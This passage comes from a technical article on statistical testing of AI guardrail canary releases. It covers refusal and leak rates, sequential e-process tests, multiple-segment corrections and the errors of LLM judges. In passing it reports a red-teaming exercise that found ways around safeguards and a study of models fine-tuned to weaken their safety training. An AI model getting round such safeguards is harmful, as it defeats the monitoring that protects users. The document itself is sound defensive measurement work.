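A count in the middle row could mean that version 2 is harmless or that it adds 1,000 refusals a day, so the sensible response is to collect more data. An operator who looked only for a significant rise would release version 2 anyway.

The figure of 9,700 applies only if version 2 adds no refusals. If the true rise in the refusal rate is 0.2 points, which the operator has said it will accept, only 0.3 points remain between that rise and the margin. The canary then needs about 28,200 conversations per arm for the same 80% chance of passing.

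With a large enough sample, a rise can be both statistically significant and clearly within the margin. Spotify's rule, described by Schultzberg and colleagues, would reject such a release. It requires every measure that must not get much worse to pass a non-inferiority test, and no measure to show a statistically significant deterioration. This caution makes sense when a small worsening may be a sign of a bug. But an operator who has decided that a rise of 0.5 points is acceptable has little reason to reject a well-measured rise of 0.3, and may only need to look into the cause before releasing the update.

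Increases within the margin can also add up over successive updates. If five updates each raise the refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points, and each passes against the version before it, the rate doubles from 2.0% to 4.0%. An operator can prevent this by also limiting the total rise since a fixed earlier version.

### The 0.38-point rise in *Constitutional Classifiers*

An improved version of the prototype classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by 0.38 points on 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes this rise as not statistically significant, which readers could easily take to mean that the classifiers had no real effect on refusals.

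How large a rise could a sample of that size have revealed? The answer depends on the refusal rate without the classifiers, which the paper shows as a bar on a chart whose scale ends at 3%. Two separate samples of 5,000 have 80% power to detect these rises:

| Refusal rate without classifiers | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 points | 0.64 points |
| 2% | 0.76 points | 0.86 points |

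All four figures are well above 0.38 points, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the classifiers added few refusals. On the invented assistant's traffic, a rise of 0.38 points would mean 760 more refusals a day. The researchers would have needed between 10,000 and 18,000 conversations per arm to detect a rise of that size reliably with a one-sided test.

The error bars in the announcement treat the refusal rates as if they came from separate samples, but the researchers used one set of 5,000 conversations. In a related test on chemistry questions, they collected the model's responses first and then ran the classifiers on them, so a classifier could add refusals but not remove them. If they did the same here, the rise consists of about 19 added refusals and no removals. By the paired test, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500,000 tries.

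The classifiers therefore almost certainly increased refusals. At 95% confidence, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true increase of between 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points. That is good evidence against an increase of a full point, but it would not satisfy an operator whose margin was 0.5 points. Anthropic could have made a stronger and more informative claim by reporting this interval instead of the lack of significance.

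### When the sample contains no leaks

Reviewers may find no leaks at all, in which case the usual standard error is zero and the formulas above break down. There is a simple replacement. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent texts contain no leak is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

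Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

If reviewers read 500 of version 2's outputs and find no leaks, the true leak rate could still be 0.6%. At full traffic, that would be 1,200 leaks a day, six times as many as under version 1. The operator needs 3,000 outputs without a leak to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

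Requiring 3,000 clean texts from a version that is only as good as the old one would be a mistake, because such a version would pass only 5% of the time. At version 1's leak rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 contains three leaks on average. Version 2 would need a true leak rate of about 0.007% to have an 80% chance of passing. If one of its 3,000 texts leaks, the upper limit on its leak rate is about 0.16%. An operator who only wants to know that leaks have not increased much should compare the two arms and accept the larger sample this requires.

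Small counts are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues asked outside testers to find ways around their safeguards. The testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system and 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The difference in the rates is therefore only modest evidence of an improvement. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the attempts as independent, and a tester may spend hours on variations of one idea.

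### Several conversations from one user

Ordinary users also ask similar questions repeatedly. A nurse who often asks about drug doses may get several refusals in a week, while someone who asks for recipes gets none. Five conversations from the nurse provide less information about the guardrail than one conversation from each of five people.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two conversations from the same user are than two from different users. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 a user's conversations all have the same outcome. If each user has $m$ conversations, the variance of the refusal rate is larger than for independent conversations by the factor

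$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

which statisticians call the design effect. It arises because each of a user's conversations is correlated with the $m-1$ others.

With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1.8. The canary that needed 10,900 conversations per arm now needs about 19,600, or roughly 3,900 users. With 1% of traffic in each arm, that takes ten days instead of five and a half. If the operator ignores this correlation and uses the ordinary standard error, the test's false alarm rate is about 11% instead of 5%.

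Heavy users make it worse. Suppose nine users have one conversation each and a tenth has 41. The average is still five, but the right value for $m$ is one that gives heavy users more weight:

$$m = \frac{\sum m_i^2}{\sum m_i} = \frac{9 + 1{,}681}{50} \approx 34,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of conversations from user $i$. The design effect is then about 7.6. A cap on the number of conversations that count from each user would bring it down, though the result would then say less about the people who use the product most.

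The design effect is also a reason to add users to a canary instead of running it longer. Doubling the number of users doubles the information. If the same users instead stay in for twice as long and have ten conversations each, the design effect rises to 2.8, and the extra conversations add only about 29% more information. However, doubling the number of users also exposes twice as many people to a possible regression.

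The operator needs an estimate of $\rho$ from past traffic to choose the canary's size, but not to analyse the results. For the analysis, a program can repeatedly resample whole users from each arm with replacement and recalculate the difference in refusal rates each time. The standard deviation of these differences is a standard error that allows for repeated conversations by the same user.

### Checking many segments

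An overall refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test on 1,000 public conversations about chemistry. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. If chemistry made up 1% of an assistant's traffic, the added blocks would raise the overall refusal rate by 0.034 percentage points.

A test on chemistry conversations alone would need only about 530 per arm to detect this rise. Because chemistry makes up 1% of traffic, the operator would have to collect 53,000 conversations per arm to get that many, which takes 27 days with 1% of traffic in each arm, or a little over five days with 5%. Sampling chemistry users more heavily would be faster but would expose more of them to the extra blocks.

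Testing many segments creates a different problem. If an operator tests 20 independent segments at a 5% false alarm rate and version 2 has changed nothing, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An operator who holds the release after any alarm would therefore stop most harmless updates. Testing each of the 20 segments at 5%/20, or 0.25%, (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the segments are not independent.

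Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real regressions. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0018, 0.0026 and 0.0090. The thresholds are 0.00250, 0.00263 and 0.00278, so Holm's method flags two segments, while Bonferroni's would flag only one.

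Both methods reduce power. With 10,900 conversations per arm, a test of a single segment has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% if no other segment is tested. Under either method, the smallest p-value has to meet a 0.25% threshold, which lowers that chance to about 37%. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 23,400 conversations per arm in that segment. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni despite its lower power, because Holm's confidence intervals are harder to explain and sometimes have no finite limit. This is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to compare an interval with a margin.

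Schultzberg and colleagues also show that the correction needed depends on the decision rule. Suppose version 2 has to pass a non-inferiority test in every segment. If it is worse than the margin allows in even one segment, it can be released only by passing that segment's test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more segments cannot increase that probability, so the false alarm rate needs no correction.

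A good update can now fail in at least one segment by chance. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, an update that changes nothing passes all ten only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the time. To keep an overall 80% chance of passing, the operator can divide the 20% risk of failure equally among the segments, so that each test has 98% power.

If every segment has a 2.0% refusal rate and a 0.5-point margin, that requires about 21,500 conversations per arm in each segment. With ten equally large segments and 5% of the invented assistant's traffic in each arm, the canary takes three weeks, even without allowing for repeated conversations. With four segments, each would need about 17,000 conversations per arm, and the canary would take one week.

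Google recommends using only the few measures that best reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. A guardrail operator could require the release to pass in a few segments where a wrong refusal does the most harm, such as medical questions. The operator could apply Holm's method to the remaining segments and, if one raises an alarm, have a reviewer read the refused conversations before anyone stops the release.

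## Checking a canary continuously

The sample sizes above assume that the operator tests the results once, on a date fixed in advance. Few operators want to wait until then, because a bad guardrail wrongly refuses more users every hour. Several statistical methods allow repeated checks without extra false alarms, though most need more data to detect the same regression.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

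Even if version 2 refuses exactly as often as version 1, the observed gap between the arms drifts up and down by chance. If the operator runs a two-sided 5% test every evening for a week on all the data so far, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 17% instead of 5%. With hourly checks, it is about 40%. More checks raise the chance of a false alarm because a gap that looks significant on Tuesday ends the canary even if it would have closed by Thursday.

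Peeking can also let bad updates through. An operator who runs a non-inferiority test every evening and promotes the new version the first time it passes will release too many versions that are worse than the margin allows.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix peeked when they used Kayenta, the company's earlier canary tool. Its tests were valid only if run once per canary, but developers ran them repeatedly, hoping to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries with two identical arms and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries, while a test designed for repeated use raised none. False alarms this frequent send developers looking for faults that don't exist and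 may lead them to stop trusting the tool.

### Planned looks

One remedy, common in clinical trials, is a group-sequential test. The operator decides in advance how many times to check the data and divides the 5% false alarm rate among those checks. Dividing it equally, as in Bonferroni's correction, would be too strict because each check reuses the data from earlier ones.

For seven daily looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses a threshold of 2.49 standard errors every day, instead of the usual 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method starts at 5.46 and falls to 2.06 on the last day. If each arm gets 2,000 conversations on the first day and the control refuses 2.0% of them, Pocock's threshold would stop a canary that refused about 3.3%, but O'Brien and Fleming's would stop it only at about 5.2%. Pocock's method is better for limiting harm early. O'Brien and Fleming's loses less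 power at the end of the week because its last threshold is close to 1.96.

The schedule is the main drawback. If complaints arrive between scheduled tests, the operator cannot add an unplanned test without affecting the false alarm rate. Some later versions let the timing of the tests vary, but the operator still has to estimate the final sample size.

In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren explain that Spotify uses group-sequential tests because its data arrive in batches. They base the choice of test on whether data arrive in batches or as a stream, and on whether the experimenter can estimate the maximum sample size. By these criteria, planned looks suit leak reviews, because reviewers deliver labels in batches and the operator knows how many texts the reviewers will read.

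### A score that can be checked at any time

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that needs no schedule. The tester keeps a running score, starting at 1. After each observation, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of that observation if a suspected change has happened, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the tester concludes that the change is real if the score reaches 16, and that nothing has changed if it falls to about 0.21.

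Wald's score is an example of an e-process, which is never negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 however the tester decides when to stop. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't make a profit on average, however they decide when to stop.

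In 1939 Jean Ville proved that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, Ville's inequality is

$$\Pr\left[\sup_{t} E_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\right] \leq \alpha,$$

where $E_t$ is the score after $t$ observations, $\sup$ means the highest value over the whole test, and $\alpha$ is the false alarm limit. To see why, suppose the gambler leaves on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average winnings would exceed $1, which fair bets do not allow. The operator can therefore look at the score every minute, for any reason, and the limit still holds.

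### A running test for refusals

Suppose the operator assigns each conversation independently, with equal probability, to the canary or the control. If the refusal rate is the same in both arms, the next refusal comes from the canary with probability one half, even when news of a data breach doubles refusals in both arms. Lindon and Malek (2020) prove this for events whose rate varies over time in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*. They compare it to one of Wald's examples, in which two guns fire at a target simultaneously so that gusts of wind affect both equally.

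The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 for each canary refusal and by 0.8 for each control refusal, and stops the canary if the score reaches 20. If the first four refusals come from the canary, the canary, the control and the canary, the score goes to 1.20, 1.44, 1.15 and 1.38. When nothing has changed, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the expected score stays at 1 and Ville's inequality applies.

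These factors suit a canary that refuses 3% of conversations when the control refuses 2%. The canary then produces 60% of refusals instead of 50%, and 0.6/0.5 is 1.2, while 0.4/0.5 is 0.8. The logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$$

per refusal. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 150 refusals. One conversation in each arm produces 0.05 refusals on average, so the test needs some 3,000 conversations per arm, or a day and a half with 1% of the invented assistant's traffic in each. Individual canaries vary widely. About half would stop within 120 refusals, but one in ten would need more than 300. If version 2 refused 10% of conversations, the alarm would come after about 26 refusals, in under three hours.

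Small regressions are harder to detect because the score's factors are chosen for a particular size of change. If the canary's refusal rate is below about 2.45%, the score tends to shrink and may never reach 20. At 2.5%, reaching 20 takes about 31,000 conversations per arm. Factors chosen for a rise to 2.5% (about 1.11 and 0.89) reduce that to 10,800.

An operator who doesn't know what size to expect can run several scores with different factors and average them, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process. Lindon and Malek average over every possible canary share. If all shares get equal weight, the score after $n$ refusals, $k$ of them from the canary, is

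$$E = 2^n\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

With 90 canary refusals out of 150, the averaged score is only about 2, while the score with factors of 1.2 and 0.8 is just over 20. If the canary's share stayed at 60%, the averaged score would reach 20 after about 280 refusals. Although it is slower here, it can detect a rise or fall of any size in the canary's share. It detects modest regressions sooner if shares near one half get more weight, which Lindon and Malek suggest when the expected change is small.

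The operator can also reverse the bet to test whether version 2 is within the margin. Suppose the margin allows the canary to refuse up to 1.25 times as often as the control, for example 2.5% against 2.0%. At that margin, 55.6% of refusals come from the canary. The operator multiplies a second score by 0.9 for each canary refusal and by 1.125 for each control refusal. This bet is fair at the margin and loses on average if version 2 is worse than the margin allows. If the two versions are equal, the second score reaches 20 after about 12,000 conversations per arm, compared with 9,700 for the fixed-size test.

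Some changes in traffic do not cancel out. If version 2 handles only security questions badly, its excess refusals will rise and fall with the number of security questions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that data also shifts while a new model is being compared, and that this problem has received little formal study. A score of 20 is good evidence that version 2 refused more of the canary's traffic, but the difference may change with next month's traffic.

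In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use a similar betting test on outcomes that are not just yes or no. A small neural network learns from earlier outputs how to bet on the next ones, and the user can set a tolerance for small changes. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models to weaken their safety training and compared the toxicity of each altered copy's answers with the original's. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

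### When one user gets several refusals

The score for refusals relies on each conversation getting its own random assignment, but a canary normally assigns whole users. Suppose every refused user rephrases twice and is refused each time. The refusals arrive in threes from the same arm, and each user multiplies the score by either $1.2^3 = 1.73$ or $0.8^3 = 0.51$. These average 1.12 instead of 1, so the bet is no longer fair. After 30 such users, the expected score would be about 30 even if version 2 had changed nothing.

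A simple solution is to count only each user's first refusal. If the operator assigns users independently and the update changes nothing, each newly refused user is equally likely to be in either arm, however often that user returns. The score grows more slowly because repeat refusals no longer count. It also misses updates that increase the number of refusals per user without changing the number of refused users, so the operator needs a separate check on repeat refusals.

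Small errors in the assumed split also matter. If a logging fault makes 50.5% of refusals come from the canary when nothing has changed, each refusal raises the expected score by 0.2%. Over 1,000 refusals this compounds to a factor of 7.4, and Ville's inequality then limits the false alarm rate only to about 37%. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) studies this compounding in scores that depend on estimated quantities, and shows that the guarantee can hold approximately for a limited time, which gets longer as the estimates improve. An operator can catch a wrong split early by also running Lindon and Malek's test on the number of users assigned to each arm.

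### Sequential testing at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues built a framework to replace one-time tests, and it compares whole distributions. One of its main measurements is PlayDelay, the time between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. The average delay can stay the same while the slowest starts, which matter most to viewers with poor connections, get much slower. For each arm, the framework estimates a curve showing the share of starts that take no longer than any given time, and draws an uncertainty band around the whole curve. The bands allow continuous checking, and developers get an alert if the two arms' bands separate at any point.

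A second rule stops the canary when no meaningful difference remains. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and the test ends once the upper limit on the largest gap between the curves falls below it. Without this rule, a canary of a harmless version would usually run forever. By the framework's formula, two arms with identical curves would need about 13,000 observations each to meet a five-point tolerance at 95% confidence.

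In the first of two case studies, a change to Netflix's app slowed the start of playback. The test raised an alarm at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the data showed that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

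A guardrail canary will rarely be that fast, because viewers start videos far more often than the invented assistant refuses a conversation. The bands are also inefficient for rare yes-or-no outcomes. Using them to meet a half-point tolerance would take about 1.3 million conversations per arm, around 100 times as many as are needed with the refusal score for a similar margin. The two stopping rules are more useful to a guardrail operator than the bands.

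For counts of events, the 2022 framework compares the times between events and assumes that their distribution does not change during the test. That assumption is reasonable for a test lasting seconds but doubtful for one lasting days. For counts that grow more slowly, Lindon and colleagues suggest Lindon and Malek's method, which compares the arms' shares of events. In a canary at a streaming company, that method took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. In a test of two signup pages, it identified the better page in about one week instead of nine.

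Later work at Netflix adds running estimates to the test. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) gives intervals for the expected number of events in each arm and for the difference between arms, all valid at every moment. In the paper's example, a code rewrite meant to speed up playback on Android devices made it crash. Customer support calls rose sharply, and the test detected the difference almost immediately. The company now monitors all its active A/B tests this way. A guardrail operator could do the same with complaints about refusals, which would also show whether a new refusal message annoys people.

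### Choosing cases as the results come in

Reviewers rarely want to read a purely random sample. If they find two wrong refusals of medical questions, they will want to read more medical questions next. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor use everything seen so far to choose which group of inputs to sample next and when to stop.

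The audit tests the hypothesis that the system meets a required accuracy in every group above a minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments. Suppose a guardrail must decide at least 90% of cases correctly, and the auditor bets that some group has 70% accuracy. Each wrong decision multiplies the auditor's score by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each correct one by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the auditor samples a group whose accuracy really is 70%, the score reaches 20 after just over 20 cases on average. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

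The auditor may choose any group but must draw cases from it at random. Hand-picking the worst-looking refusals would break the guarantee. An alarm shows that some group falls short but does not prove which one. Because the auditor chooses which groups to sample, the sample cannot estimate the guardrail's average accuracy.

Passing the audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues also test the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used the budget. Rejecting it means that the system passed this particular audit. Concluding that no group fails also requires assuming that the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group. In the simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed audits by weak auditors.

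An operator who needs an estimate more than a pass-or-fail decision could use *CELEUS* (2026), a method for choosing which items to label from a fixed pool, such as a set of replayed conversations. The most informative items are more likely to be selected, but every unlabelled item must keep some minimum chance of selection. The method updates a confidence interval after each label, so the operator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In experiments on language models, it needed 54–62% fewer labelled items than the methods it was compared with.

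### The cost of checking at any time

A one-sided fixed-size test needs about 3,000 conversations per arm to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% with 80% power. By that point, the running score would have reached 20 only about 63% of the time. Extending the maximum to 4,400 conversations restores 80% power. The average canary with this regression would still end sooner than under the fixed-size test, after about 2,600 conversations, because many alarms come early.

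Continuous checking loses more power when the size of the change is unknown. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare tests on 100 normally distributed observations. A fixed-size test detects a given change 91% of the time. Wald's test detects it 79% of the time if the tester knows the size of the change, and 47% if the tester has to estimate it from the data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a similar gap, 90% against 44%, and say that existing methods often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed-size test.

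These comparisons are somewhat unfair to sequential tests because they leave out the benefit of stopping early. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example in which a fixed-size test has 95% power with 2,676 observations. A sequential test checked only once, at that sample size, has 73% power, but when checked continuously it needs fewer observations on average.

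An operator can avoid most of the lost power by fixing the maximum sample size. Koning and van Meer show how to follow any fixed-size test as the data arrive. They calculate the probability that the test will end in an alarm if nothing has changed, given the data so far. Holmes and Walker stop as soon as this probability passes a high threshold, and make the final test slightly stricter to compensate. In their examples, the maximum sample needs to be only about 2% larger than the fixed-size test's, and the average sample is often about 25% smaller when there is a real change.

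This is probably the best choice for a canary with a firm end date, such as one week. It is less suitable when the operator may want to extend the canary or keep monitoring after the release because, unlike an e-process, it depends on the planned final size.

### Increasing the canary's share in steps

Many operators ramp up a canary in steps, for example from 1% of users to 5% and then 25%. Everyone still on version 1 can serve as the control. With no change in the refusal rate, the canary then produces 1% of refusals at the first step, 5% at the second and 25% at the third, so the factors have to change. If the canary has a share $s$ of traffic and the operator bets that it refuses $r$ times as often as the control, the factors are

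$$\frac{r}{1+(r-1)s} \text{ for a canary refusal,} \qquad \frac{1}{1+(r-1)s} \text{ for a control refusal.}$$

For equal arms and $r = 1.5$, these are the familiar 1.2 and 0.8. On the invented assistant's traffic, with independent conversations and a rise from 2% to 3%, a score starting at 1 would perform as follows:

| Canary share | Factor for a canary refusal | Factor for a control refusal | Average time to alarm | Extra refusals before the alarm |
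|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.493 | 0.995 | 17 hours | 14 |
| 5% | 1.463 | 0.976 | 3.5 hours | 15 |
| 25% | 1.333 | 0.889 | 55 minutes | 19 |

The operator can carry the score from one step to the next, and the 5% limit covers the whole ramp. Running three separate tests at 5% instead would raise at least one false alarm in about 14% of harmless ramps. If the score is 4 at the end of the first step, it only has to grow fivefold to reach 20. As Koning and van Meer explain, this is equivalent to running the next test at a 20% false alarm rate.

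Adding up raw counts across steps can make identical versions appear to differ. Suppose both versions refuse 2% of conversations on a day when the canary has 1% of traffic, and 4% on a day when it has 25%. Over both days, the canary refuses 3.9% of its conversations and the control 2.9%. The score avoids this error because it compares each refusal with the canary's share of traffic at the time.

Carrying the score forward delays detection if a fault appears only at a later step, perhaps because of heavier load. After two uneventful days at 1% and one at 5%, the score would typically have shrunk to around $10^{-11}$. A rise from 2% to 3% that began at the 25% step would then take nearly nine hours to detect. Zhou and colleagues face the same problem when an auditor needs time to find a weak group, and they solve it by splitting the initial stake among scores that start at different times.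 With three steps, the operator could start a new score of one third at each step and add the three scores together. The newest score has to grow 60-fold, which takes about 1.3 hours.

An operator usually raises the canary's share by keeping its existing users and adding new ones. A user refused at the first step may therefore be refused again at the second, in the same arm. To keep the bets fair, the operator should count only each user's first refusal in the whole ramp.

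By the table's estimates, a small first step does little to reduce the number of extra refusals, because a larger canary also reveals the fault sooner. Starting small does much more to limit harms that take a fixed time to discover. If reviewers need a day to notice that version 2 has doubled the leak rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the delay causes about two extra leaks when the canary receives 1% of traffic, ten at 5% and fifty at 25%.

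## Labelling samples with a judge that errs or changes

The tests so far assume every label is correct. Refusals in the main model's own words and missed leaks can be found only in the conversation text, and few operators can pay people to read tens of thousands of conversations per release. Most therefore use keyword rules or a model as a judge. Both make mistakes, and a change in those mistakes can look like a change in the guardrail.

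### Keyword rules, judges and people

A keyword rule marks a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, such as "I cannot". The rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same label, but models often refuse without using any of the listed phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a test on 200 responses that two people had labelled. A list of 31 phrases found only 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly marked 4 of the 106 other responses as refusals. A judge trained for the task found 87 refusals and wrongly marked 13 other responses. The rule's sensitivity, the share of refusals it found, was 56%, and its specificity, the share of other responses it left unmarked, was 96%. The judge's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 88%.

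In a hand check of 67 responses flagged for containing a refusal phrase, *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found four that were really answers, all with the phrase somewhere in the middle. Searching only the opening words would have avoided those four errors but missed nine real refusals.

Good judges usually agree with people about refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses when judging whether each one complied fully, partly or not at all. Judges are less reliable on whether an answer was harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges across many models, and the correlation between them was 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. Training also matters. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on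 similar data caught nearly all harmful outputs, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a different dataset.

When judges mislabel a response, they tend to count a non-refusal as a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judge models disagreed with the human majority on 5 of 50 responses, and in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a pair of judges disagreed with a human reader on 8 of 89. In 12 of these 13 cases, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the people did not.

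Some of these replies are ambiguous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three people disagreed on about 11% of responses to a set of tricky prompts. In one reply, the model said it could not give specific advice about bed bugs, then offered general information. Two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Annotators also sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes.

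For leaks, the gap between fixed patterns and language models is wider. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) reports that patterns alone found 25.7% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, while a language model alone found 95.6%. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) measured 57.4% for patterns and 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on children's cancer notes.

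The judge's instructions also affect how many identifiers it misses. When Burkin's model also had to check its own findings, it threw out about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues reduced the number of missed local identifiers from 61 to 13 by telling the model which kinds to look for, such as the hospital's abbreviations and building names.

When human reviewers miss an identifier, it is usually because they did not notice it. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, every disagreement between clinicians arose because one of them had overlooked something. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that annotators overlooked identifying details in 65 of 2,066 notes they had marked as anonymous. Showing reviewers what the judge found therefore makes sense, but only after they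 have read the text themselves.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the invented assistant's model writes all its refusals as ordinary text. If $\theta$ is the true refusal rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the judge marks a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

of conversations as refusals. The first term counts the refusals it finds, and the second counts answers that it wrongly marks.

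| True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 95% | 99% | 2.88% |
| 2.5% | 95% | 99% | 3.35% |
| 2.0% | 95% | 98.5% | 3.37% |

In the first row, about a third of the marked conversations are not refusals. Answers outnumber refusals 49 to 1, so a small error rate on answers has a large effect. In the last row, the guardrail has not changed, but the judge's specificity has fallen by half a percentage point. If the operator labelled version 1's outputs before that change and version 2's afterwards, the measured refusal rate would rise by about as much as in a real regression from 2.0% to 2.5%.

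Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the first row, it gives (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.94, or 2.0%. For the last row, an operator who still assumed 99% specificity would get 2.52%, so the correction does not help if the judge has changed unnoticed.

Benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to these errors. The trained judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* correctly labelled 90% of a nearly even mix of refusals and other responses. With the same error rates on the assistant's traffic, it would report a refusal rate of 13.9% instead of 2.0%. Its specificity would probably be higher on ordinary recipe questions, but the operator needs to measure that on real traffic.

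The operator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. That adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error of the corrected rate as approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}},$$

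where $n$ is the number of conversations that only the judge has labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of answers and refusals in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 conversations, and its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99% were estimated from 200 refusals and 1,000 answers. If the operator treats those estimates as exact, the 95% interval for the refusal rate is 2.0% ± 0.35 points. Including their uncertainty widens it to ± 0.73 points. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, it would still be ± 0.65 points, because nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on only 1,000 answers. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels implies that this calibration set should contain about 15 answers for every refusal.

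If the judge is too inaccurate, the operator would do better to use the human labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 95% sensitivity needs a specificity above about 98.3% for the corrected estimate to beat one from a random human-labelled sample the same size as the calibration set. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies was good enough, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

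The correction is almost useless for leaks. With the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the judge would flag 1.09% of texts at a true leak rate of 0.1%, and 1.19% if that rate doubled to 0.2%. A tiny error in the estimated specificity would hide the difference. The judge works better as a filter, with people checking every text it flags. In the earlier example of 37,000 texts, that cuts the reading from 617 hours to about seven. People also need to read a random sample of the texts it does not flag.

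### When the judge errs differently on the two versions

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, most of the bias cancels in a comparison. The measured difference between the versions is the true difference multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's $J$. With a $J$ of 0.94, a true rise of 0.5 points appears as 0.47 points.

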